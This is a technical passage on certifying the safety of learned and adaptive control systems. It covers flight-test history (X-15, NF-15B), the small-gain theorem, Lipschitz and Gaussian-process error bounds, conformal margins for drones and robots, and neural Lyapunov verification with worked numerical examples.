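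In a later NASA analysis, Barshi and colleagues instead trace the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, and the disturbance to managers who hadn't required tests of the experiment's motor under flight conditions. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams to the malfunctions. His control inputs suggest that he mistook which of two display modes a critical instrument was in. In their timeline, the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before he reported the spin, whereas the simulated loss of the tail surface was permanent. Another NASA analysis, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), similarly attributes the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures and their effect on the pilot's decisions.

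Barshi and colleagues still conclude that loads from the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the controller when he switched to manual control. According to a NASA (2015) article on the review, engineers had considered the oscillation harmless when they looked at the control system on its own. The usual account is therefore probably right that the adaptive controller helped to make the accident fatal, though wrong about how the accident began. A stability proof for the MH-96 would have needed assumptions about the tail's speed limit and the slack in its linkages, and it still wouldn't have covered a pilot misreading an instrument.

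### A neural network in flight

Some four decades later, NASA flew an adaptive controller with small neural networks on the NF-15B, a modified fighter. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes tests in which engineers simulated damage by reversing and strengthening how the canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to angle of attack. This made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The networks adjusted their weights in flight whenever the aircraft's response differed too much from that of a reference model. The table converts the measured gain margins into the percentage by which the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

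| Canard setting (normal = 1) | Gain fall allowed, no adaptation | Gain fall allowed, with adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | no flight | 12° | no flight |

At a setting of −1.50, adaptation restored most of the margin that the simulated damage had removed. The aircraft also followed the reference model more closely, but not closely enough to meet the test's handling target.

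But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a manoeuvre that swept through a range of frequencies, and one reached its limit. The loop's gain kept rising, which improved the match to the reference model but reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that this could eventually excite vibrations in the aircraft's structure. The algorithm doesn't measure stability margins, so it would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations began. As with the controllers in Rohrs's study, adapting to reduce an error also reduced the stability margin.

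The figures with adaptation are also approximations, because Bosworth calculated them with the networks' weights fixed at their average values during the manoeuvre. Dydek (2007), in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, points out that gain and phase margins are tools for linear controllers and don't apply to adaptive ones. The measurements therefore describe a series of fixed controllers and don't prove that the changes from one to the next are safe. For protection during the tests, the engineers limited the weights, made the networks ignore small errors and ran safety monitors on a separate processor.

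NASA was more conservative with its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, keeping a fixed-gain controller and adding a simple adaptive part that raises the gain when tracking errors are excessive and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear. The 2015 article describes this design as directly tied to classical stability margins.

### Designing for a set of plants

Robust control, which developed largely in response to problems like Doyle's, requires a controller to work for every plant in a stated set. The designer separates the loop into a block Δ, which contains the model error, and a block M, which contains everything else, including the controller and the nominal model. Each block's output is the other's input.

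The gain of a block is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input, where size is the square root of the signal's square added up over time. The small-gain theorem says that if both blocks are stable on their own and

gain(M) × gain(Δ) < 1,

then the closed loop is stable. To see why, let r be an outside signal that enters the loop and e the total input to M. What returns after one trip around the loop is at most gain(M) × gain(Δ) times the size of e, so

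‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + gain(M) × gain(Δ) × ‖e‖,

and therefore

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖/(1 − gain(M) × gain(Δ)).

If the product is 0.8, for example, the loop can enlarge r at most fivefold. The theorem requires only a limit on the size of Δ, so one calculation covers every stable error up to that size, regardless of the equations that describe it.

In Doyle's example with f = d = 10, the gain of M is 100. The theorem therefore guarantees stability if the error in the actuator's strength is below 1%, and the loop does become unstable when the actuator is 1% too strong. Although the design was optimal, an engineer who had calculated this gain would have rejected it.

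The theorem can also show that a fixed controller keeps the plant from Rohrs's example stable. With a = −1, the gain of M is 2/3. The neglected fast dynamics change the plant's response by at most 1.16 times the response the model predicts. The product of these two numbers is 0.77, which is below 1, so the loop is stable. The adaptation mechanism has infinite gain, so this test can't certify a loop that contains it. Failing the test doesn't prove a loop is unstable, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

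This protection limits performance. When applied using only the largest gain of each block, the theorem allows values of a down to about −3.2, while the true limit for this plant is −17. At −3.2, the feedback reduces a constant disturbance about 7-fold, compared with about 35-fold near −17. A designer who also knows how the size of the error varies with frequency can compare the gains at each frequency separately, lower a to almost −17, and so use a more aggressive controller while keeping the guarantee.

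The theorem doesn't supply the limit on Δ, so a learned component still needs a separate bound on its error.

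## Turning uncertainty in a learned model into a bound

The small-gain theorem and the contraction bound both require a limit on a learned model's error, and data alone can't establish one. A model that matches a thousand measurements exactly could be wrong by any amount between two of them, because the measurements don't rule out a sudden jump there. Every bound on the error therefore requires an assumption, usually that the plant responds smoothly or that future data will resemble past data.

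### Planning with a margin

In the braking example, planning for 6 m/s² instead of the estimated 8 m/s² makes the car brake 8.3 m earlier. An engineer can justify the lower figure by showing that the estimate is wrong by at most 2 m/s². If more data halves this error limit and leaves the estimate unchanged, the controller can plan for 7 m/s² and start braking at 28.6 m instead of 33.3 m, recovering 4.8 m of the 8.3 m. The car stops in time under either limit, and the extra data only makes its braking less conservative.

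This works only if the new limit is correct. If the engineer claims an error of at most 1 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 7.6 m/s.

Engineers call this method constraint tightening. Suppose a planner has to keep some function g of the state at or below zero. Let x̂ₖ be the state it predicts for step k, eₖ the largest possible distance between that prediction and the actual state, and c the most that g can change per unit of distance. The plan is safe if

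g(x̂ₖ) + c·eₖ ≤ 0 at every step.

The size of eₖ depends on feedback as well as on the model. If the steering car's model can be wrong by 0.1 m per step, the controller that halves any deviation keeps the car within 0.2 m of its planned path, as it did with gusts of that size. That leaves 0.65 m of the 0.85 m clearance on each side for the path. A planner that ignored feedback would have to add up the errors. They could reach 1 m after ten steps, which is more than the clearance, so it would reject every ten-step plan.

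### Limiting how fast a network's output can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. Suppose a network predicts the car's deceleration from the depth of water on the road. Let L₁ be the Lipschitz constant of the real brakes and L₂ that of the network. If the network's error is at most e₀ at some measured depth, then at a distance r from that depth its error is at most

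e₀ + (L₁ + L₂)r,

because the truth and the prediction can each move away from their old values, in opposite directions. With e₀ = 0.5 m/s², L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 1 m/s² per millimetre, and no depth more than 0.5 mm from a measurement, the error is at most 2 m/s². Measuring three times as densely brings the limit down to 1 m/s². This gets expensive when the network has more inputs. With five of them, measuring three times as densely in every direction takes 243 times as many measurements.

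Engineers can control L₂. A typical network layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then sets negative results to zero. The second operation never moves two outputs further apart, so the layer can enlarge a difference by at most σ(W), the largest singular value of W. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of these values. Three layers with values of 2, 3 and 1.5 give a limit of 9, though the true constant is often smaller, because the layers may not all stretch the same direction. In spectral normalisation, developers rescale each matrix during training. For a network with n layers, they use

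W̄ = γ^(1/n) · W/σ(W),

which keeps the product at γ, a value they choose.

No training method can control L₁ because it is a property of the road and the brakes. Grip changes abruptly at the edge of an ice patch, so L₁ may have no useful value there.

### Two drones with learned aerodynamics

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, used spectral normalisation on a four-rotor drone. Near the ground, the air from the rotors pushes back on the drone in ways that standard models describe poorly. A network predicted this extra force from the drone's state and motor commands, and the controller compensated for it. They proved that the position error settles within a distance of

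ε/(λ(K − Lρ)).

Here ε is the largest error in the predicted force, λ and K are the smallest feedback gains on position and velocity, L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and ρ limits how much the commands change in one step relative to the tracking error. For example, with ε = 1 N, λ = 2 per second, K = 5 kg/s and Lρ = 1 kg/s, the drone ends up within 12.5 cm of its target.

Spectral normalisation limits L in this formula. This also helps the controller calculate its commands, which depend on the predicted force, which itself depends on the commands. The controller repeatedly substitutes its last command into the equation, and this converges if L is small enough. But spectral normalisation doesn't provide ε, the limit on the force error. Shi and colleagues assume that this limit exists, and support the assumption by pointing out that networks tend to do well on new data that resemble their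 training data. The theorem converts a force error into a distance, so anyone using it must first find the force error.

In flight tests, after training on less than six minutes of flight data, the controller reduced the height error in landing from 13 cm to zero. On a path that crossed a table, where the ground effect changes at the edge, it reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 cm.

A later drone from the same group adapted to wind. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions to learn aerodynamic features common to all of them. In flight, an adaptive controller changes only the weights that combine these features into a force. To avoid the fragility of earlier adaptive controllers, they adapt the weights using both the tracking error and the error in the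 predicted force, and add a term that restrains the weights. They also prove exponential stability. In winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the average tracking error was 66% lower than with a conventional nonlinear controller, and 42% and 35% lower than with two leading methods that estimate the wind force directly.

### Gaussian-process confidence bands

A Gaussian process reports its own uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. It is a probability distribution over functions. As Schoellig and colleagues set out, the engineer has to supply a prior mean, a noise model and a kernel, which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The measurements then turn this prior into a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for every input x, and the confidence band is

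μ(x) ± βs(x).

With a single measurement y, the formulas are short. Let m be the prior mean, s₀ the prior standard deviation, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and c the correlation between the function's values at x and at the measured input. Then

μ(x) = m + c(y − m)s₀²/(s₀² + σ²)

s(x)² = s₀²(1 − c²s₀²/(s₀² + σ²)).

Suppose the engineer expects a deceleration of 7 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1.5, and measures 8 m/s² at one water depth, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. A common kernel sets the correlation between two depths to c = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between them and ℓ is a length the engineer chooses. With ℓ = 1 mm, the correlation is 0.88 at a depth half a millimetre from the measured one. The predicted mean at that depth is 7.8 m/s², and the band for β = 2 runs from 6.2 to 9.4. Far from the measurement, the band widens to between 4 and 10, so a controller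 that plans for the lower edge brakes earliest where it has the least data.

At β = 2, the band contains the true value at any one input with a probability of about 95%. For a controller that visits many states, the band must contain the true value at all of them. Adding up the failure probabilities for 1,000 states shows that β = 4.1 is enough for 95% overall, which roughly doubles the margin.

These probabilities are correct only if the prior is. Suppose the grip really varies over 0.25 mm instead of 1 mm. The measurement then gives almost no information about the grip half a millimetre away, and the chance that the deceleration there is below 6.2 m/s² is about 26%, not the 2.3% that the band implies. The engineer can't detect this mistake from a single measurement. With more data the engineer can estimate ℓ, but the estimate may not hold for roads outside the data.

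A wrong noise model has a similar effect. If 100 measurements at the same depth have independent errors of 0.5 m/s², their average is accurate to about 0.05 m/s². If one badly calibrated sensor shifts all 100 by 0.5 m/s², the average is off by the same amount, but the band shrinks as if the errors were independent.

Gaussian processes also become slow with large data sets. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, replace them with several neural networks trained on the same data, and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of missing data. For each state variable they calculate

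noise variance/(noise variance + disagreement variance),

and allow only plans along which the average of these ratios stays above a threshold. If the noise variance is 0.09, a disagreement variance of 0.01 gives 0.9 and one of 0.27 gives 0.25. Earlier safety modules of this kind had no such rule and failed often, because the planner could choose actions whose predicted results looked safe only because the model was wrong about them.

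Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that their predicted regions contain every state the plant can reach. The proof assumes that wherever the ratio is high enough, the model has negligible bias and does not underestimate the noise. This is a strong assumption, because networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong prediction. In experiments with a simplified version of the method, exploration was much safer than with the earlier modules, but these results can't show that the assumption holds for a new machine.

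### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error limit without any assumption about smoothness or the shape of the noise. The engineer sets aside n measurements that played no part in training, calculates the size of the model's error on each, and sorts the errors. The limit for a new error, with a failure probability of δ, is the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the engineer has set aside 19 emergency stops, and the four largest errors are 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.6 m/s². For δ = 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the limit is the eighteenth smallest error, 2.0 m/s².

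This method assumes only that the order of the stops carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability. The next stop's error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 earlier errors. It exceeds the eighteenth smallest of those 19 only if it is one of the two largest of the 20, which has a chance of 2 in 20.

For δ = 1%, the position would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so no finite limit exists. The engineer needs at least 1/δ − 1 measurements, which is 99 for a failure probability of 1% and almost a billion for one in a billion. Like road testing, conformal prediction therefore needs a very large amount of data to guarantee a very small failure probability.

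The probability is also an average over all stops. If 95% of stops happen on dry roads, a limit that holds in 94.7% of dry stops and no wet stops still holds in 90% of all stops. An engineer can calibrate a separate limit for wet roads, but must first recognise that they are different and have data from enough wet stops.

### Conformal margins in control from camera images

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to robots that see only through a camera. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, so engineers don't have to define a state for objects like a rope. Another predicts how the list will change after an action. A third network estimates the typical size and direction of the prediction error, and conformal prediction scales this estimate until it covers the required share of the errors. For a plan of T steps with a total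 failure probability of δ, each step gets δ/T, so a plan with ten times as many steps needs about ten times as much calibration data.

The safety constraint is itself learned. A classifier g gives a negative score to images it considers safe, and the planner requires

g(ζₖ) + η + τₖ ≤ 0,

where ζₖ is the planned list of numbers at step k. The margin η covers most of the classifier's mistakes on unsafe images. The margin τₖ covers the prediction errors that can build up by step k, after allowing for feedback.

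The table shows the share of simulated runs that satisfied the constraint, with about 35 runs per entry. In the middle column, the planner used the constraint without a margin for prediction errors.

| Task | No constraint | Constraint, no error margin | Constraint and error margin | Safe and reached the goal, with error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a joint within an angle range | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
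| Carry a cube below a height limit | 0% | 31% | 94% | 94% |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 54% | 69% | 100% | 89% |

The margin made the most difference for the cube. For the rope, it prevented every collision, but some runs no longer reached the goal. Even with no collisions in 35 runs, the true collision rate could be up to about 8%, by the calculation used for road tests. Nath and colleagues also had two real robot arms stretch a rope, but they used the basic planner, which has no safety margins.

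The proof assumes that prediction errors during control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. To make this plausible, the data was collected from varied random runs. But a planner chooses actions that its model rates highly, and these can include the actions whose effects the model predicts least accurately.

### A margin that updates in flight

A drone can keep recalibrating as it flies, which helps when the wind changes. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight around two obstacles while fans blew at 7.6 m/s. The quadrotor had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. A network learned the effect of the wind during the flight, and the controller added a conformal margin, updated ten times a second, to its safety constraint.

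Errors from a minute ago may not be exchangeable with the next one, so the method gives an error that is j measurements old a weight of ρʲ, with ρ below 1. The unknown next error gets a weight of 1 and is treated as infinite. However long the drone flies, the old weights add up to less than ρ/(1 − ρ), so the infinite error always has more than 1 − ρ of the total weight. The confidence of any finite margin must therefore be below ρ, which means below 99% when ρ = 0.99. A smaller ρ lets the margin follow the wind more closely but lowers this limit.

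The table gives averages over five real flights for each controller.

| Controller | Average distance from the 1 m limit | Time spent inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learned model | 27 cm | 0.06% |
| Older adaptive method, constant wind term | 6 cm | 53% |
| Network learning in flight, starting after 4 s of data | 18 cm | 1.43% |
| Network learning in flight, starting after 20 s of data | 16 cm | 0.38% |
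| Network trained beforehand on 150 s of flight | 14 cm | 0.41% |

Learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case margin did, and far more safely than the older adaptive method, but the drone still crossed the limit. Pan and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing safety at all times with a probability bound, which they set to 90% on the real drone. That probability applies to each prediction separately, so at 100 commands a second, the wind's true effect could lie outside the margin ten times a second without contradicting the bound. Most of these misses are harmless because the drone is not at the limit when they happen. In simulation, they set the probability to only 60%, and the method had no violations in ten trials of each setting.

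The margin in these flights also relies on an approximation, because the drone can't measure the wind's effect directly and has to estimate it from noisy changes in velocity. Pan and colleagues derive a stricter margin that uses Lipschitz constants instead of the approximation. In single-obstacle simulations, a robot learning online stayed an average of 1.1 to 2.6 m from the obstacle with the strict margin, compared with 0.16 to 0.36 m with the approximate one. When the disturbance varied over time, the robot stayed further away with the strict margin than with a controller that learned nothing.

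### Counting the examples a design needed

Conformal prediction keeps some data out of training, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* presents a method that uses all the data both to train the model and to compute the bound. Suppose an engineer has N recorded gusts and wants a controller that keeps the car in its lane. The algorithm starts with an initial controller and finds the gust that pushes the car furthest out of its lane. It adds this gust to an empty training set, retrains the controller, and repeats the search among the remaining gusts. It stops when the controller keeps the car in its lane under every gust outside the training set.

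The remaining gusts then serve as a test, although the algorithm has looked at them. If the training set contains k gusts at the end, the probability that a new gust pushes the car out of its lane is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. To a close approximation, ε is the solution above k/N of

Nε × C(N, k)ε^k(1 − ε)^(N−k) = δ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k gusts from N. The factor after the multiplication sign is the chance of exactly k failures in N trials. For N = 1,000 and δ = 1%, a controller that needed 10 gusts has a bound of about 2.5%, and one that needed 50 has a bound of about 7.8%. A design that needs few examples is one that the rest of the data already confirm.

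The method did well on a forced-oscillator benchmark, where the task is to draw a region that will contain the oscillator's future final states. From 2,000 simulated final states, it produced regions with an average bound of 3.4% at 99% confidence. By the equation above, this corresponds to about 37 selected points out of the 1,800 not used for the initial design. Typical regions from conformal prediction and from an ordinary test set were 12% to 13% larger for the same bound.

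The theorem allows any training algorithm, including one that nobody understands, but the recordings must be independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. This assumption is reasonable for gusts, which don't depend on the controller. But the engineer has to simulate the car to find out how a new controller would have handled a recorded gust, and the bound doesn't cover errors in the simulation.

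### Why calibrated margins fail when the controller changes

Prediction errors, unlike gusts, depend on the controller. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in safety filters, which change an action when a model predicts that it would be unsafe. Their Koopman model adds nonlinear functions of the state as extra variables so that a linear equation can predict the next step. They set an error margin to cover 95% of the model's errors under the policy that collected the data. The margin covered 94% to 96% of errors on new runs of that policy, but on policies produced by reinforcement learning it covered as little as 3% for simulated quadrotors and 0.2% for the simulated runner HalfCheetah. Coverage tended to be lower the more a policy's actions differed from those of the original policy.

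An error margin calibrated on data from one policy can fail under another. Suppose the plant obeys x′ = 0.9x + u and the policy that collects the data always chooses u = −0.5x. Every data point then satisfies x′ = 0.4x. The model x′ = −0.1x − u fits the data perfectly, although its coefficient on u has the wrong sign. Its errors on fresh data from the same policy are zero, so the calibrated margin is also zero. If a new policy chooses u = 0, the model predicts −0.1x when the true next state is 0.9x.

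The quadrotor data were nearly as uninformative. The policy that collected them added so little random noise to its actions that only about 3% of the actions' variation was independent of the state. In one quadrotor model, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by 37%, 352%, 92% and −238%, so the estimate for one motor had the wrong sign. Simchowitz and colleagues found a related problem in imitation learning, where two plants that needed opposite corrections could not be distinguished using recordings of a single expert.

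Kushwaha and Biron tried recalibrating the margin on data from the new policy while keeping the old model. This restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. On one quadrotor task, the margin for the altitude limits exceeded the largest correction the motors could make in one step. Adding much more noise during data collection and refitting the model worked better. Median coverage then rose to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks, but reached only 64% and 53% on two simulated walking and running tasks, where the model describes the feet's contact with the ground poorly.

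Even 95% coverage per step would not guarantee a safe episode. To guarantee one, conformal methods must divide the allowed failure probability among all steps and constraints. With the available calibration data, that would have required an infinite margin on every quadrotor and pole-balancing task. Kushwaha and Biron included conformal safety theorems for this kind of filter in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew them because they assumed an exchangeability that training a new policy breaks.

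A recent proposal is to test the finished closed loop. The engineer fixes a list of margins in advance, from large to small, and runs the controller with the first margin for a set number of new episodes. If few enough are unsafe, the engineer moves on to the next margin, and stops at the first one that fails. The result is the last margin that passed. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe, a margin may have no more than 8 unsafe episodes in 300. Trying several margins doesn't weaken this confidence, because the procedure can return a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

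Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed with some margin, and none of these was unsafe in more than 4% of 200 further episodes. On most tasks, the certificate reduced performance only slightly. On the walking task, 80% of episodes were unsafe with the original margin. The certified margins reduced this to 0.1%, but the average reward fell from 2,546 to 318 because the robot stayed safe largely by moving slowly.

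The certificate requires no assumptions about the model, but it covers only one fixed policy under the conditions of the test. When the simulated quadrotor was 5% heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks. Replacing the Koopman model with the simulator's own physical model, which had not been updated for the extra weight, didn't help, because the motors had too little spare thrust. Because the certificate comes from a test, it can't support a limit of one in a billion, just as road testing can't.

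## Proving properties of learned controllers and perception

A neural network controller is a formula whose parameters are all known to its developers, so they can calculate bounds on its output over a whole range of inputs at once. They do not need statistics for this, as they do to bound the error of a learned plant model. If they also have a model of the plant, they can use these bounds to prove that the controller stabilises the plant or keeps it inside a safe set. Perception is harder to verify because nobody has a formula for the images a camera might record.

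### Training a certificate with the controller

A stability proof needs a Lyapunov function V that decreases at every step. Guessing V by hand is rarely possible when a neural network controls the plant. Dawson and colleagues note that an established automatic method, sum-of-squares optimisation, works only for polynomial dynamics and scales poorly to high-dimensional states. An alternative is to train a second network as V.

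Developers train the two networks together on sampled states. If each step has to remove at least a fraction κ of V, the penalty at a state x is

max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)),

where x′ is the next state under the controller. The penalty is zero wherever the condition holds, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it elsewhere. A policy can learn from this penalty alone, without a reward.

Developers build some properties into the networks instead of training for them. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, subtract the Lyapunov function V's value at the equilibrium from its value everywhere, so that V is exactly zero at the equilibrium. The controller's output at the equilibrium must also exactly match the action that holds the plant still, or the plant drifts away and the proof fails. Li, Zhong and colleagues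 (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found a mismatch in two earlier methods, which made their convergence guarantees unsound.

Developers can check V only inside some box of states, and the plant might leave the box while V is still falling. A tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, deals with this by requiring one of two things for every x in the box:

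- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is also in the box.

If the plant starts in the box with V below ρ, its next state is also in the box and has a lower V, and the same argument applies to every later step. The states in the box with V below ρ therefore form an invariant set inside the plant's region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which it converges to its equilibrium.

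A barrier function, which is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, can also be a trained network. If the network satisfies the barrier condition, the plant cannot cross the edge, which proves safety rather than stability.

### Searching for counterexamples

A training loss of zero shows only that the condition held at the sampled states. Suppose it fails in a pocket that fills one millionth of the box. A sample of 100,000 random states has a 90% chance of missing the pocket. The plant may enter it often, though, because its trajectories aren't random. If the pocket contains a second equilibrium that attracts nearby states, the plant can settle there from a much larger region and never reach its target.

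Developers therefore search for failures deliberately, in a cycle researchers call counterexample-guided training. They start from many states and repeatedly move each one in the direction that brings it closest to violating the condition. They add any state that violates it, called a counterexample, to the training data, then retrain both networks and search again. After several searches find nothing, they run a verifier, a program that tries to prove the condition for every state in the box.

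The cycle needs a good starting point. Li and colleagues (2025) tried the cycle alone on a pole balanced on a cart and on a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. None of the resulting controllers passed even a test on simulated trajectories. They therefore added an earlier training stage that mixes states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. Random sampling would rarely find states inside it, since the final region for the cart filled less than 1% of the training box.

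After this first stage alone, every controller passed the trajectory test, but none passed the search for counterexamples. After both stages, all of them passed the search. A failure of the Lyapunov condition doesn't show that the controller is unstable, because the problem may lie in V. The first-stage controllers may well have been stable, but nobody had proved it.

Developers can also include the verifier's calculations in the training loss. Training then raises the lowest value the condition could take anywhere in a small region, instead of its value at sampled points. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, this "certified training" produced a planar quadrotor controller that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained with the counterexample cycle.

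### How α,β-CROWN checks a region

The verifier α,β-CROWN treats the plant model, the controller and V as one chain of simple operations. It computes a lower bound on a quantity that must be positive, such as the decrease in V. Linear operations are easy to handle exactly, so the difficulty lies in the nonlinear ones. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves a positive input z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

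Suppose z lies between l and u. If this range doesn't extend to both sides of zero, the ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation. If it does, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier can adjust α to get the best limit, which accounts for the first letter of its name.

A small example shows the whole procedure. When a car is e centimetres from the lane centre, a network moves it back towards the centre by

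s = 35 − e + 2·ReLU(e − 30) − 2·ReLU(e − 40)

centimetres in one step. Let V be the offset e, and consider offsets from 20 to 50 cm. The network never moves the car by more than 15 cm in this range, so the car can't cross the centre, and V falls at every step if s is always positive.

A lower limit on s needs a lower line for the first ReLU, which s adds, and an upper line for the second, which s subtracts. The lower line is α(e − 30). The second ReLU's input runs from −20 to 10, so its upper line is (e − 20)/3. Substituting both gives

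s ≥ 35 − e + 2α(e − 30) − (2/3)(e − 20).

The right side is linear in e, so its minimum is at one end of the range. It equals 15 − 20α at 20 cm and 40α − 35 at 50 cm. The best choice is α = 5/6, which makes both about −1.7. This result is inconclusive, because the network might push the car outwards somewhere, or the lines might be too loose.

The verifier then splits the range, here at 35 cm, and treats each half separately. From 20 to 35 cm, the second ReLU is always zero. With α = 1/2,

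s ≥ 35 − e + (e − 30) = 5.

From 35 to 50 cm, the first ReLU equals e − 30 exactly, and the upper line for the second is (2/3)(e − 35). This gives

s ≥ 35 − e + 2(e − 30) − (4/3)(e − 35) = (65 − e)/3,

which is at least 5 in this half. The network therefore moves the car at least 5 cm towards the centre from every offset in the range, and the offset falls to 20 cm or less within six steps.

With several layers, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with lines in terms of the layer before it until only the input remains. This accounts for different terms depending on the same input. A cruder method would find the range of each term separately and combine the lowest values of all three, although no single offset produces them together. For the unsplit range, it would get a limit of −35 cm instead of −1.7 cm.

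With several state variables, the verifier splits boxes instead of ranges, often along the axis where the linear limit varies most. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The proof is complete when every box has a positive limit. If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown".

In practice, checks also exclude a small region around the equilibrium, as the example excluded offsets below 20 cm. Both V and its decrease approach zero there, so even slightly loose bounding lines make the result inconclusive. The proof then shows that the plant enters a small set and stays in it, but not that it converges to the exact equilibrium.

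### What verifiers can prove now

Verification of neural networks in isolation has improved greatly. A standard test uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers solved all 186 problems in this test, within a limit of 116 seconds each. But proving these properties of the networks' advice doesn't show that aircraft following it will avoid each other.

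The competition's Lyapunov benchmark does include the plant. It tests whether V falls under a learned controller for a planar quadrotor, whose state is two position coordinates, a tilt angle and their rates of change. Each of the 80 problems covers the states where V lies between two chosen values. α,β-CROWN and a verifier called Vibecheck each proved the condition in 68 problems and found counterexamples in the other 12. No other verifier proved the condition in any problem. The competition's rules limited the benchmark to six hours, an average of four and a half minutes per problem.

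The plant model in this benchmark is itself a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion. The proofs don't cover the difference between this network and the equations, or between the equations and a real drone.

Proofs about the equations themselves usually take longer. In continuous time, the Lyapunov condition multiplies the slope of V by the plant's rate of change, and linear bounds on products are loose. Li and colleagues (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to handle these conditions. Wei and colleagues wrote their own verifier for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. They use this constant to bound how sharply V can curve, which gives tighter bounds on V than the Lipschitz constant alone. Their proofs also allow for disturbances up to a known size. The table gives the time each group needed to check that V falls.

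| Plant | Variables in the state | Li and colleagues (2025) | Wei and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 21 hours | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 58 hours, for a thin band of states | 8 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | not attempted | 9.5 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no proof | not attempted |

The columns can't be compared directly, because the two groups used different networks and regions. Within each column, though, the time rises steeply with the number of state variables. If a proof must divide each axis into 20 pieces, it needs 400 boxes for two variables, 64 million for six and about 4,000 trillion for twelve. A verifier needs fewer when big boxes are enough for large parts of the region, but Wei and colleagues prove that their worst-case limit on the number of boxes grows exponentially with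 the number of variables.

Tighter enclosures slow this growth but don't stop it. If the verifier uses only the Lipschitz constant, the error in its limit shrinks in proportion to the width of a box. If it also uses the slope at the centre of the box and a bound on curvature, the error shrinks with the square of the width. To reduce the error a hundredfold, the verifier then needs boxes a tenth as wide instead of a hundredth. For six variables, that means a million times as many boxes instead of a trillion.

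The choice of certificate also affects how much computation verification takes. Contraction is a property of pairs of trajectories, so a verifier has to search over both a state and a displacement from it. For a planar quadrotor, this doubles the number of search variables from six to twelve.

### Proofs, searches and simulated trajectories

Researchers often report a region of attraction in the same way whether they proved it or only tested it. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues separate three levels of evidence. They proved stability only for plants with two or four state variables. For three six-variable plants, a strong search found no counterexamples. The region they report for the planar quadrotor is about 150,000 times larger than the best earlier one, but it is supported only by this search. Their 58-hour proof for the same plant shows only that the plant can't leave one particular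 set.

For the quadrotor with twelve variables, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, at most about three in a million starting states fail, with 95% confidence. However, longer searches often still found states where the Lyapunov condition failed, so the certificate is wrong, even though the trajectories are good evidence that the controller usually works.

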